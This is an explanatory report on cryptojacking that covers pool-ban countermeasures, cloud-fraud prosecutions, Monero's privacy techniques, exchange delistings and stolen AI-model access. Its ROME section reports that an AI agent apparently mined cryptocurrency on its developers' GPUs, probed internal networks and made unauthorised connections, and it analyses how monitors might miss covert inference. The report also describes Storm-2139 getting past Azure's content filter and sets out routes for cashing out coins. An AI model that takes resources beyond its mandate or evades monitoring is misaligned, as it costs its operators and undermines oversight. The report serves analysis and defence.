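In the best-known result, Akamai says the whole campaign's income fell 76%, from almost $50,000 a year before the test to $12,000 a year after it. The percentage is correct, but the researchers projected both amounts over a year and did not observe a year of losses. The proxy they describe accounts for only $26,000 of the $38,000 difference. They don't explain the remaining $12,000, although they may have disrupted other proxies too, since they had the addresses of all of them. Paganini (2025), in *Disrupting the operations of cryptocurrency mining botnets*, repeated the figures a day later without testing them. Akamai reported no later measurement that would show whether the campaign recovered.

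XMRogue needs a different method for machines that connect directly to a pool, because false shares would only get the researcher's own address banned. The researchers found a second rule in the source code of mining pool software that bans a wallet for one hour if more than 1,000 workers, or connected miners, use it at once. They could copy the thief's wallet address from the malware and log in with it more than 1,000 times to trigger the ban. Minexmr had applied a similar test to Freebuf's real machines, whereas XMRogue simulates the extra machines.

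The researchers tried this on a campaign at MoneroOcean, another public pool. The campaign's hash rate fell from 22,000 hashes a second to zero, then recovered once they stopped the false logins. The target was very small and would have earned only about $170 a year at the rate of income Akamai assumed for the larger campaign. The test shows that the method works while someone keeps running it, and each ban lasts only an hour.

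A ban on a proxy is also usually temporary, so the thief can wait for it to expire or move the proxy to a new address. Akamai argues that such changes are hard because the thief would have to modify the entire botnet, whereas an honest miner hit by the same method could change his own address or wallet. That is true if the malware contains the proxy's IP address. If it contains a domain name that the thief controls, he can redirect every machine by editing one DNS record, as Freebuf's operator could with his aliases. A defender would then have to find the new proxy and repeat the attack.

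Pools can also drop the automatic ban. Anyone can trigger it by sending 1,000 logins under an honest miner's wallet, and an operator would have good reason to remove it if rivals or vandals began doing so. XMRogue is therefore most useful against thieves who seldom maintain their machines, and its effect lasts only if defenders keep using it.

### Mining without a pool operator

A thief who mines alone sends no shares to a pool, so neither method works on him. Whether he can tolerate the irregular income depends on how much computing power he has stolen. Monero's network adds about 720 blocks a day, and WhatToMine's April 2026 figures imply that its miners together computed about 6.3 billion hashes a second. At 3.3 million hashes a second, the campaign behind Akamai's first test would have found a block about every three days on average. The MoneroOcean campaign would have waited over a year.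 Solo mining is therefore realistic only for larger botnets, which are also the ones pools are most likely to notice.

Smaller thieves could get a steadier income from P2Pool, whose members' computers keep a shared record of one another's recent shares. When any member finds a block, the block divides the reward among the members in that record, in proportion to their work. Nobody holds the coins in between or can ban a wallet. P2Pool charges no fee. In April 2026, WhatToMine listed it with 7.5% of Monero's computing power, from 576 miners.

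Cryptojackers had little obvious reason to switch to solo mining or P2Pool while ordinary pools kept paying them. Both alternatives also require a full Monero node, which Akamai's researchers suspected was putting cryptojackers off. But one node can serve many hijacked machines, so the cost per machine is small.

A server of this kind also exposes a thief in other ways. The hosting company can switch it off, and investigators who find its address in the malware can ask the company about it. P2Pool lets its members see the wallet addresses that receive payments, so researchers could still add up what a known wallet had earned. But, as with the Fareit botnet, they would have no pool operator to ask for the internet addresses connected to that wallet.

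## Exchanges: the Parks cloud-fraud case and the delisting of Monero

The exchange is the other chokepoint in cryptojacking, after the mining pool. The US case against Charles O. Parks III, an Omaha man who called himself CP3O online, shows this step in detail because prosecutors described the money's route as far as the Mercedes he bought with it.

### The Parks case

From January to August 2021, Parks opened accounts with two cloud providers and used more than $3.5 million worth of computing without paying, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's August 2025 news release, *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. He did not break into anyone's machines. Prosecutors did not name the providers, but DCD, a news site about data centres, reported that prosecutors placed one company's headquarters in Seattle and the other's in Redmond, Washington,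 which suggests Amazon and Microsoft. The Seattle company lost $2.5 million and the Redmond company more than $969,000.

He registered the accounts under various names, company affiliations and email addresses, including some at the domains of two companies he ran, MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC. Creative Collaboration's *Alleged cryptojacking scheme consumed $3.5M of stolen computing to make just $1M* (2024), a repost of an Ars Technica article, quotes at length from the indictment, which has more detail on the Seattle provider. Prosecutors alleged that Parks repeatedly asked for instances (rented virtual machines) with graphics processors, launched tens of thousands of them, mined in several pools and used tools to track which instances were mining in which pool.

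To explain why he needed so many machines, Parks told one provider that he was building an online training company and wanted "to serve 10,000 students simultaneously", but he had no such company and no students. He also persuaded the providers to let him pay later, and deflected their questions about his data use and growing debts. The Seattle provider suspended accounts, but Reddick, in *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking*, reports that Parks twice began using a new account within a day of a suspension for nonpayment and fraud.

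Parks mined Ether, Litecoin and Monero worth more than $970,000 in total, or about 28 cents for each dollar of computing, so a paying customer would have lost money.

To turn the coins into dollars, he used exchanges, an online payment provider, ordinary bank accounts and a marketplace for non-fungible tokens (NFTs), blockchain records traded as a form of ownership of digital items such as pictures. Someone can buy an NFT with mined coins and resell it so that the money seems to come from selling art, but prosecutors didn't describe in their releases what Parks did on the marketplace. He also structured his transfers, arranging them to avoid the reports that US law requires on certain transactions. SecurityWeek's *Cryptojacker Arrested, Charged for Defrauding Cloud Providers of $3.5 Million* adds that he allegedly moved some of the money into CP3O LLC's bank account and used it to secure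 a $75,000 loan. He spent the proceeds on the car, jewellery, first-class hotel rooms and travel.

Officers arrested Parks on 13 April 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024). Prosecutors had charged him with wire fraud, money laundering and unlawful monetary transactions. That December he pleaded guilty to wire fraud, according to the department's *Nebraska Man Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Case*. In August 2025 Judge Eric Komitee sentenced him to a year and a day in prison, ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and the Mercedes, and deferred setting the amount of restitution.

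### Which step exposed him

Prosecutors don't explain in any of these three releases how investigators identified Parks, but the cloud accounts are the most likely lead. He had opened some of them with email addresses at his own companies' domains, so the providers had records that led to those companies. They also had reason to report him, because they had already asked about unpaid bills and suspended accounts.

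Exchanges and banks held records that investigators could use to show who received the money from the coins and how the recipient tried to hide its source. An exchange that follows anti-money-laundering law asks new customers for a name, an address and an identity document, keeps the records, and reports suspicious transactions to the authorities. Dollars withdrawn from an exchange usually go to an account at a bank that has made similar checks. But the checks didn't stop Parks from cashing out. In a YouTube video from September 2022, he boasted that he had bought the Mercedes by April 2021, about four months before the scheme ended.

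The video came too late to alert the providers, since the scheme had ended a year earlier. It could have helped investigators, because in it Parks described spending ten days writing "a really nice crypto script" and not working for the rest of the year.

Parks pleaded guilty to the count of getting computing power by deception, and he would have committed that fraud whatever he ran on the machines. If he had used the graphics processors to run AI models for himself, the providers would have had the same account records and unpaid bills, but investigators would have had no coin sales to trace and prosecutors would have had no proceeds to support the other two charges.

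In a smaller case, the exchange records lead directly to the thief. Joshua Armbrust had resigned from Digital River, an e-commerce company in Minnesota, and between December 2020 and May 2021 he used its Amazon cloud account to mine Ether. He cost the company more than $45,000 and made a little over $7,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Minnesota Man Pleads Guilty in “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (2025). He moved the coins from a wallet to two accounts at Coinbase, a large US exchange, sold them and sent the dollars to his Wells Fargo bank account. The Department's indictment announcement said both Coinbase accounts were solely in his name, so anyone who traced the Ether there on its public ledger needed only to ask who owned them. He may have been caught another way, though, because a former employee who could log in to the company's account was an obvious suspect.

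In an earlier case, prosecutors accused a Singaporean man named Ho of using more than $5 million in unpaid cloud computing to mine coins. He opened accounts under the identities of a California game developer, a Texas resident and the founder of an Indian technology company, and the game developer's staff paid some of the bills before anyone noticed the fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that he spent the coins or exchanged them for ordinary money on marketplace websites. Someone who can open a cloud account under another person's name may also be able to pass an exchange's identity checks that way.

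Some exchanges also don't want to know who their customers are. According to Blockworks' *DOJ Busts Crypto Exchange No One Has Heard Of*, US prosecutors charged the founder of Bitzlato, an exchange registered in Hong Kong, with processing more than $700 million in illicit funds, and alleged that it marketed itself to criminals as a "no-questions-asked" exchange. American, German and Finnish authorities later took down the online infrastructure of Garantex, which had processed at least $96 billion in cryptocurrency since April 2019, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Garantex Cryptocurrency Exchange Disrupted in International Operation*. That total includes legal transactions as well as illegal ones. Both exchanges handled far more money than any known cryptojacker has earned, so a cryptojacker's deposits would have been a tiny part of their business.

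### How Monero hides payments

An investigator can follow Bitcoin or Ether from a thief's wallet to an exchange, as researchers did with the early Bitcoin botnets. Monero's designers set out to prevent this by hiding the recipient, the sender and the amount, each with a different technique.

All three techniques rely on multiplying a public point G on an elliptic curve by a secret number x. Computing xG is easy, but working out x from xG is, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible. The number x can therefore serve as a private key and xG as the matching public key.

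**Stealth addresses** hide the recipient. A Monero address contains two public keys, A = aG and B = bG, and the recipient keeps a and b secret. To make a payment, the sender's wallet picks a random number r, includes R = rG in the payment, and sends the coins to a new one-time key:

P = hash(rA)G + B

The recipient's wallet can calculate rA without knowing r, because rA equals aR. It uses this value to check each payment on the ledger and recognise its own. To spend the coins, the recipient needs the private key hash(aR) + b, which nobody else can calculate. Outsiders see only P, which looks random, and the next payment to the same address goes to a different P. A researcher who finds a thief's Monero address in malware can't look up its income on the ledger, which is why pools' records mattered so much in the study of Monero botnets.

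A Monero holder can give an auditor the wallet's private view key, which lets the auditor see incoming payments but not spend them. An exchange could ask customers for this key, but a thief could hand over the key for a different wallet.

**Ring signatures** hide which coins the sender is spending. Each payment records one or more outputs on the ledger, each an amount of coins that one private key can spend. When a Monero user spends an output, the wallet picks 15 outputs belonging to other people as decoys and produces a signature proving that the signer holds the key to one of the 16, without showing which. An investigator tracing the coins backwards has 16 possible sources, then up to 256 one step earlier and up to 4,096 one step before that. Tracing them forwards is no easier, because an output can keep appearing as a decoy in strangers' payments long after its owner has spent it.

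The network still has to stop people from spending the same coins twice. Each signature therefore includes a key image, a value that the wallet calculates from the output's private key. The same output always produces the same key image, so the network rejects a payment if its key image has already been used. Outsiders can't tell which output produced a key image.

To hide an amount v, the wallet writes a commitment to the ledger, C = yG + vH, where G and H are public points and y is a random number that disguises v. Suppose someone spends 10 coins by sending 3 to a shop, keeping 6.99 as change and paying a fee of 0.01. The wallet chooses the random numbers so that they cancel out. Anyone can then subtract the commitments for the outputs, along with the public fee, from the commitment for the input and check that nothing is left. The wallet must also prove that no amount is negative. Otherwise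 a cheat could create one output of minus 1,000 coins and another with 1,000 too many, and the sum would still balance.

Analysts can still narrow down which of the 16 outputs is the real one by ruling out any they know belong to themselves or to a cooperating exchange. Timing can also help, because people often spend coins soon after receiving them. Wallets therefore try to choose decoys of similar ages.

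More importantly, the techniques protect only what appears on the ledger. Someone who sells monero to an exchange has to tell it which account to credit, and the exchange sees the amount and the time, as the table shows.

| | Bitcoin's ledger | Monero's ledger | An exchange that receives monero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Address | One-time key | Customer's account |
| Coins spent | Exact output | One of 16 outputs | One of 16 outputs |
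| Amount | Visible | Hidden | Visible |
| Time | Visible | Visible | Visible |

The exchange therefore knows who sold the coins but can't tell where they came from. An investigator may be able to find the source in a mining pool's records. Suppose a pool's website shows a payment of 4.21 monero to a thief's wallet every Monday, and an exchange customer deposits slightly less every Tuesday. The match isn't proof, but it gives the police a name to look into. A thief can avoid such a match by waiting before selling and by selling irregular amounts.

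### Exchanges stop trading Monero

Exchanges can use Bitcoin's ledger to spot deposits linked to theft or ransom payments. They can't check Monero deposits this way, which gives them a reason to stop handling the coin. On 6 February 2024, Binance (2024), one of the largest exchanges, announced that it would end trading in Monero and three other coins on 20 February. It listed general factors, including trading volume, network security and new regulatory requirements, but gave no reason specific to Monero. The Block's *Binance to delist Monero after previously adding 'monitoring tag;' XMR drops 15%* (2024) reports that Binance had earlier put a "monitoring tag" on the coin.

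Monero's price fell more than 15% within three hours, according to ForkLog (2024). CoinDesk's *Binance to Delist Monero Privacy Token; XMR Slides* (2024) reported a fall of about 30% that day, to a 20-month low. Customers could withdraw their monero from Binance until 20 May, giving them more than three months to move it elsewhere.

Binance kept only Monero perpetual futures open for trading. These contracts follow the coin's price without anyone delivering the coin, and they settled in USDT, a token whose issuer aims to keep it worth one dollar. They let people bet on Monero's price but don't help a thief who has monero to sell.

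Kraken, another large exchange, then announced that it would stop supporting Monero by 31 October 2024 for customers in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It cited regulatory changes (Gitonga, 2024, *Kraken to delist Monero (XMR) in the European Economic Area*). Monero's price fell about 8%, from $154 to $141. It had fallen much more after Binance's announcement, perhaps because Kraken's decision affected only one region and traders had already seen a larger exchange drop Monero.

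Kraken's deadline came two months before the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation began to apply to exchanges. The regulation bars trading platforms from listing coins with a built-in anonymising function unless the platforms can identify the coins' holders and transaction history. An exchange can identify its own customers, but it can't reconstruct Monero's transaction history, so a licensed platform in the EU would find it hard to list the coin legally.

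From 10 July 2027, the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, Regulation 2024/1624, will forbid banks, other financial firms and crypto businesses to keep anonymous accounts or accounts that let customers hide their transactions, including through coins that enhance anonymity. The earlier law concerns which coins a platform may trade, but this one also covers businesses that only hold coins for customers. Neither law stops people from keeping monero in their own wallets, so a cryptojacker in the EU can still collect the coins but will have fewer legal businesses to sell them to.

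### Ways to sell monero without a large exchange

ForkLog reported that after Binance's announcement, Monero's developers advised users to trade on other exchanges, on decentralised exchanges or through atomic swaps. Holders can also use instant swap services.

Instant swap services are the simplest of these. A customer chooses the coin he wants, say bitcoin, gives an address to receive it, and sends his monero to the service's address. The service then sends him the bitcoin, minus its fee. Many services don't require an account and ask for identification only when a deposit looks suspicious. The operator holds the customer's coins during the swap, so he can freeze or steal them, and he may keep records that the police can request. Some services get their coins from larger exchanges, so swaps could also become more expensive if enough exchanges drop Monero.

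**Atomic swaps** let two people trade coins without trusting each other or anyone else. Suppose a thief has monero and wants bitcoins from a buyer. The best-known method works like this:

1. The thief and the buyer each create half of a secret key. Anyone who knows both halves can spend monero locked under the combined key.
2. The buyer locks his bitcoins in a payment with a time limit.
3. The thief sees the bitcoins on the ledger and locks his monero under the combined key.
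4. The buyer sends the thief an incomplete signature for the bitcoins, which the thief can complete only with his own half of the key.
5. The thief completes the signature and takes the bitcoins. The finished signature appears on Bitcoin's public ledger, and by comparing it with the incomplete one, the buyer can calculate the thief's half of the key and take the monero.

If the thief doesn't claim the bitcoins in time, the buyer can take them back. This reveals the buyer's half of the key in the same way, so the thief can recover his monero. All the time limits are on the Bitcoin side because Monero's ledger can't enforce them. The method needs no operator who could freeze coins or answer a police request. But both sides have to run special software and wait for the ledgers to confirm each step, and the thief has to find someone willing to trade the amount he wants at a reasonable price.

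Decentralised exchanges match buyers and sellers without a company that holds their coins. Haveno, which is built around Monero, also lets people trade monero for ordinary money. The seller's monero goes into an escrow that needs two of three keys to open, held by the seller, the buyer and an arbitrator. The buyer pays the seller directly, for example by bank transfer, and the seller then releases the coins. If they disagree, the arbitrator decides. The seller avoids centralised exchanges, but if he accepts a bank transfer, the buyer may see his name and his bank sees a payment from a stranger. A thief who sells often could attract the bank's attention.

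Someone who swaps monero for bitcoins still has to convert them to ordinary money, because a landlord is no more likely to accept bitcoins than monero. If he takes them to an exchange that checks identities, it will know his name, but it can trace the bitcoins back to the swap service or whoever bought the monero, and nothing on Bitcoin's ledger connects them to mining. If he had deposited monero instead, the exchange would at least have known that he was selling a privacy coin.

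### Whether delisting made cashing out harder

Cashing out takes a cryptojacker time, loses him part of the coins' value to fees and poor prices, and exposes him to the risk of being identified. Monero's price and trading volume measure this delay, loss and risk only indirectly.

Monero's price later recovered. WhatToMine's April 2026 figures imply that Monero's miners together earned about $208,000 a day. They received about 432 new coins a day (720 blocks at 0.6 monero each), so one monero was worth roughly $480, more than three times its price after Kraken's announcement. Delisting may still have held the price down, but it didn't make the coin worthless to thieves.

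A lower price also hurts a cryptojacker less than it seems. When the price falls, honest miners who pay for electricity switch off their machines, the difficulty drops, and everyone still mining earns more coins per hash. A cryptojacker doesn't pay for electricity, so they can keep mining and collect the extra coins.

Reported trading volume could overstate or understate how much monero people were selling. Binance's futures added to the volume of Monero trading after the delisting, although thieves could not use them to sell coins. Atomic swaps and private sales may not appear in the published totals, so reported volume could fall even if people were selling just as much monero.

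Cryptojackers also have little monero to sell compared with the rest of the market. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil traced 4.37% of all monero to malware. If thieves still mined that share of new coins, they would together have about 19 monero a day to sell, worth about $9,000 at the April 2026 price. A few small swap services could handle sales of that size. The real share could be much higher or lower, since nobody has repeated the measurement on the same scale. A single operator with thousands of saved coins would find it harder to sell them quickly without lowering the price.

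Fees would have to be extremely high to make mining unprofitable for a thief. Even if the owner of the $26,000-a-year proxy in Akamai's first test spent $1,000 a year on servers, he would lose money only if a swap service kept more than about 96% of his coins, not counting his own time. An honest miner whose electricity costs 90% of what he earns would start losing money once fees passed 10%, so higher selling costs drive out honest miners long before thieves.

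The main argument for delisting Monero is that it makes cashing out riskier for thieves. Each large exchange that drops the coin removes a fast, cheap way to sell it, so thieves have to deal with operators who may cheat them, swap partners who may be slow to appear, or banks that notice odd payments. Police can also watch a smaller number of outlets more easily, and the Bitzlato and Garantex cases show that governments can act against an exchange that accepts criminals' money. Delisting also keeps an exchange from processing deposits it cannot check.

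The opposing argument is that delisting moves sellers away from the businesses most likely to know their names. If Armbrust had mined Monero and sold it at Coinbase, the exchange would have known who he was, as it did when he sold Ether. If he had used a swap service first, police would also have needed that service's records, assuming it kept any. Because Monero hides the earlier trail, the exchange account may be the only place where an investigator can find a name. Delisting stops sellers as careless as Armbrust and Parks from creating that record.

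The second argument seems stronger for cryptojacking. Thieves were still building mining botnets in October 2026, more than two years after Binance's delisting, so cashing out evidently remained cheap enough to be worthwhile. But switching to another coin has become less attractive. Parks and Armbrust both mined Ether, which stopped using proof of work in September 2022 and can no longer be mined. Monero is still one of the few valuable coins that ordinary processors can mine profitably when someone else pays for the electricity. A Monero ban covering both exchanges and swap services would therefore leave cryptojackers with fewer alternatives than Bitcoin botnets had in 2013, when they could switch to Litecoin.

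The EU's 2027 rule could do some of this, because it is likely to cover swap services that take custody of customers' coins as a business in the EU. A service based elsewhere could keep accepting monero from people in the EU unless regulators blocked it, and atomic swaps have no operator to regulate. In both cases the thief would still receive bitcoins, and the exchange that turned them into euros would have to ask for his name.

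## ROME: an AI agent that mined coins on its developers' GPUs

Every cryptojacker described so far was a person who chose to mine on someone else's computers and expected to collect the coins. In December 2025, a development team linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, reported that an AI agent had started mining cryptocurrency on the graphics processors (GPUs) the team was using for training. The team found no such person behind the mining.

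*Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a technical report mostly about training methods, describes the incident in two paragraphs. The team posted the report on 31 December and revised it on 4 January 2026, but it drew wide press coverage only in March. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately answered questions for Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), so those two paragraphs remain the main first-hand account.

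### What ROME is and how the team trained it

ROME is a language model with 30 billion weights, built on Alibaba's Qwen3. Only about 3 billion of them are active at a time, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. ROME works mainly on software tasks. It reads a request, runs commands, edits files, checks the results and tries again. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in published software, it fixed 57.4%.

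The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training software makes whatever it did in successful attempts more likely. ROME worked on each task inside a sandbox meant to isolate its commands and limit its network access. After each attempt, the software ran a set of tests and gave a positive reward only if the result passed all of them. The software then adjusted the model's weights and had the updated model make more attempts.

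Each attempt requires inference, because the model has to run to choose its next action. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this stage used about 70% of the resources for reinforcement learning. Their software switched GPUs between running the model and updating its weights so that they didn't stand idle. The team's GPUs were therefore already running inference for the agent before any mining took place on them.

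### What the team found and what it left out

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. The violations included traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach internal network resources. The team first suspected a break-in or badly configured network rules, but the alerts recurred at irregular times over several training runs.

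The team then compared the alert times with the training run records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed that it had started the steps that led to the traffic. The agent had also made an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. None of this was requested in its tasks or needed to complete them.

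Wang and colleagues write that the mining took GPU capacity away from training and raised their costs, whereas Axios describes an attempt to mine. Wang and colleagues don't name the coin, mining pool or wallet, or report how many GPUs the mining used, how long it ran or how much it produced. They also don't explain how the agent's code reached the GPUs or got past the sandbox's network limits. GPU use alone doesn't establish that a pool accepted any shares or paid anyone.

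Who would have received the coins depends on where the mining program got its wallet address. If the agent created a wallet and its keys existed only in the sandbox, nobody could have spent the coins after the sandbox closed. The agent could instead have copied an address from an example file, and a stranger would then have received the coins.

Alternatively, an outsider may have hidden a miner in a software package that the agent installed for its task. The mining traffic would still have coincided with the agent's commands, but an ordinary cryptojacker would have collected the coins. Wang and colleagues write that the agent started the steps "proactively", which counts against a hidden miner, but they don't quote any of the logs.

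The agent may not have been ROME. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons* noticed that the incident appears in the part of the report about preparing training data. There, the team also used stronger models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and Anthropic's Claude, to produce examples for ROME to learn from. However, Wang and colleagues explicitly link the behaviour to reinforcement learning, which makes ROME the more natural reading.

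### Why an agent might start mining

Wang and colleagues call the agent's behaviour "instrumental side effects" of using tools during reinforcement learning. The phrase is ambiguous, because an instrumental action serves a further goal, while a side effect happens without being the goal.

If the agent mined coins as a means to some other goal, it may have been gathering resources. AI safety researchers have long argued that a capable system with almost any goal would have reason to acquire money and computing power, since both have so many uses. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected ROME with this argument. The LessWrong post went further and claimed the model had concluded that money would help it finish its task. Wang and colleagues report no such reasoning, as another commenter pointed out.

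Mining would also have been a poor way to finish the task. ROME's reward depended on passing tests, and coins could help only if the agent spent them before the attempt ended. The stage in which the agent works on its tasks can last hundreds of seconds. In April 2026, WhatToMine listed earnings of about $33 a day for mining Monero at a million hashes a second, or about 11 cents in five minutes. This small payoff makes it less likely that ROME mined to finish its task, but doesn't rule it out, because a model can follow a useless strategy.

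The mining could instead be a by-product of exploration, the trying out of different actions during training. The training software can't tell which actions in a successful attempt actually helped. ROME's software divided each attempt into chunks, most of which ended when the agent used a tool, and gave each chunk a weight:

weight = γ^Δ × R

Here R is the reward for the whole attempt, Δ is the number of chunks between this one and the end, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ were 0.9, a chunk ten places before the end would get about 35% of the final reward, whether it repaired the code or started a miner. Training would then make whatever the chunk did more likely in later attempts. Mining could therefore become more common even if it earned no money, as long as the agent's work still passed the tests.

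This explains how mining could persist, but not why the agent started. The model may have learned about mining from its earlier training data, which included code from about a million popular GitHub projects, where mining programs are easy to find. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* also attributes the behaviour to exploration, without giving a source. Wang and colleagues don't report whether mining became more common during training, which would be a useful test. The irregular alerts show no steady increase.

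Another comment on the LessWrong post offers a third explanation. It quotes a message on the social network X, attributed to Alibaba, about a model assigned to investigate abnormal processor use on a server. According to the message, the model went beyond its instructions and simulated a miner so that it would have a suspicious program to investigate. This would explain why it chose mining, since a hidden miner is a common cause of abnormal processor use, and it would mean the agent had no use for the coins.

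But the quotation is second-hand and doesn't fit the report perfectly. It concerns a server's main processor, whereas the report describes mining on GPUs. A simulated miner also doesn't need to contact a pool, so the simulation alone doesn't explain the traffic that the firewall flagged. Some readers doubted the whole incident, partly because a text detector had classified the passage as AI-written. Even if the detector was right, that wouldn't show that the alerts didn't happen.

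The published evidence supports exploration or a simulated miner more than a plan to raise money. The logs could probably show which explanation is right, especially if they include the model's reasoning before it started the miner.

### How defenders usually detect mining

Defenders look for network connections to known mining pools, unencrypted Stratum messages and, when the traffic is encrypted, the regular timing of a miner's long-lasting connection. Wang and colleagues don't specify which of these signs triggered the alerts.

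Defenders also search the machine itself. Google Cloud advises customers who receive a mining alert to contact the machine's owner, check the flagged program's name and location, and examine any programs using a lot of processor time. It also suggests searching stored files for words common in mining programs, such as "xmrig", "ethminer", "randomx" and "btc.com". In guidance updated in June 2025, Huawei Cloud similarly mentions suspicious files marked "xmr" or "mine", and warns that mining uses so many resources that other services slow down.

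None of these signs is reliable alone. A thief can rename a file, and a server that renders video or trains a model may also run at full load for days. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has a detection rule called *Crypto miner process observed* that raises an alert when a program starts with settings typical of a miner. In April 2026 Datadog began replacing it with a rule that combines several signs of mining, and it expects the new rule to be more accurate.

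### If the agent had used the GPUs for inference

If the agent had instead used the same GPUs to run a model for a purpose unrelated to its task, it would not have needed a mining pool, so its traffic would have contained no pool address or Stratum messages for the firewall to detect. It also would not have needed to download a model, because the team's servers already had one.

The extra requests could also have looked legitimate. In one mode of the team's system, a proxy program passes every request that the agent sends to its model on to the GPUs that run the model, and requests for some other purpose could have taken the same route. The firewall evidently monitored some internal traffic, since it flagged attempts to reach internal resources, but the extra requests would have gone to a service that the agent was supposed to use. An administrator would have had to notice that there were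 too many of them or read what they contained.

A search for mining software would have found nothing. The developers themselves had installed SGLang, the program that ran the model. Software for running AI models would look out of place on a hijacked web server, but a search for the mining words that Google Cloud lists would probably miss it.

Processor load is the one sign that mining and inference share. In the team's system, demand for inference peaked just after each update to the model's weights, then fell while the last few attempts finished. A miner that kept running or a steady supply of inference requests would have filled these quiet periods, and someone who compared GPU use with the training schedule could have spotted either. However, high GPU use is normal in AI training, and measuring load doesn't show what is being calculated.

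Inference can also load a GPU less steadily than mining. A miner always has another nonce to try, but a model serving a single agent sits idle while the agent's commands run. With a long queue of requests, these idle periods disappear, and the load may look as steady as a miner's.

The table compares mining with inference on the training servers that ROME's developers used and on a hijacked server that normally does no AI work.

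| Sign | Mining | Inference on the training servers | Inference on a hijacked server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to a pool | Yes, though a proxy or alias can disguise it | None | None |
| Stratum messages | Yes, though encryption can hide the contents | None | None |
| Software | Mining program | The developers' own model software | Model software that the owner didn't install |
| Load | High and steady | Higher than the schedule predicts | Higher than usual, steady or in bursts |

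A thief who controls a hijacked server from elsewhere still has to send requests and receive the model's answers over the network. To a firewall, this can look like ordinary encrypted web traffic, with short requests going one way and longer answers coming back, often in small pieces as the model produces them. The volume is small, since a million words of English take up only about six megabytes. Defenders also have no equivalent of a list of mining pools to check, because the computer at the other end can be anywhere.

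ROME's developers also kept records of the agent's commands during training, and they used the mining alerts to identify which episodes to examine. If the agent had run extra inference instead of mining, they would have had to search the records without those alerts, for example by looking for commands unrelated to the assigned task. The agent's attempts to reach internal resources would still have set off alerts, because those alerts didn't depend on mining.

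After the incident, the team created training tasks with planted hazards, such as malicious files in a software project, and example solutions that avoided them. Axios reports that the team also tightened the restrictions on the model. Both measures target unauthorised actions in general, so they could also discourage an agent from taking GPUs for its own inference.

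## Stolen access to AI models, sold to customers

Stolen inference produces no mining traffic for a firewall to flag, but a thief who sells it still has to cash out. The businesses that can interfere with him are different from those that can interfere with a cryptominer.

The cloud security company Sysdig coined the word LLMjacking in May 2024 (an LLM, or large language model, is an AI model that works mainly with text). *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described thieves who stole a company's cloud login credentials from a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, and used them to target ten AI services. According to Sysdig, the thieves intended to sell access to other criminals while the account's owner paid the bill.

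Sysdig estimated that in the worst case such a theft could cost the victim $46,000 a day. The estimate was based on 2024 models, and at least one actual bill has since come close. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that three developers in Mexico were charged about $82,000 in two days, or $41,000 a day, after their key to Google's Gemini models was compromised in February 2026. They said that Google had not offered to reduce the bill.

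### How the trade works

A seller first needs access to a model. Programmers sometimes leave API keys in published code, and thieves run programs that search for them. Some companies also run models on internet-connected servers without a password, so anyone who finds the server can use the model. The seller then tests the keys and servers, since a key may no longer work and a server may offer only a weak model.

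He could simply sell the keys, but a buyer could then copy a key or pass it on. Many sellers therefore put a reverse proxy, a server that passes requests along, between their customers and the stolen access:

1. The customer sends a request to the proxy, with a password that the seller has issued.
2. The proxy adds a stolen key and forwards the request to the AI provider.
3. The provider accepts the key, runs the model and charges the key's owner.
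4. The proxy passes the answer back to the customer.

The customer never sees the stolen key, so if it stops working, the seller can switch to another one without telling anybody. The AI provider sees the internet address of the seller's proxy but not the customer's. The proxy can also spread one group of customers over many stolen accounts, whereas a mining proxy makes many machines look like one miner.

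Smith's *AI Token Jacking* reports that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found criminals feeding stolen keys into grey-market proxy services within minutes of getting them. One victim's charges reached nearly $1 million before it stopped the traffic.

The seller also needs a shopfront, such as a website or chat channel, and a way to take payment. The price normally has to be lower than the official one, because most customers could buy access to the same model legally, without the risk of suddenly losing it. The seller can charge more to people whom the provider won't serve or who want to make things it forbids.

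### Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited images on Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft calls the group responsible Storm-2139 and sets out its allegations in the *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025).

Customers used a program called de3u to request pictures by typing descriptions, without writing any code. The program sent each description to the group's reverse proxy, which forwarded it to Azure with a stolen key. OpenAI's DALL-E model made the picture, and the proxy saved a copy on a computer rented from Amazon, recorded the description and sent the picture to the customer. The program also reported when Azure's content filter had rejected a request, which helped the group learn how to get around the filter. Microsoft says the defendants made thousands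 of harmful images this way, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

Microsoft filed its lawsuit on 19 December 2024 against ten people whom it could not yet name, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. In February 2025 it named four of them:

- Arian Yadegarnia, of Iran
- Alan Krysiak, of the United Kingdom
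- Ricky Yuen, of Hong Kong
- Phát Phùng Tấn, of Vietnam

Microsoft dropped its claims against a person in Illinois, whom it linked to the proxy software, to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. Another unnamed defendant appeared to live in Austria. Microsoft said the remaining seven were users of the service. Three of them didn't appear to have made any forbidden images, so they may only have wanted to use a model without paying the official price.

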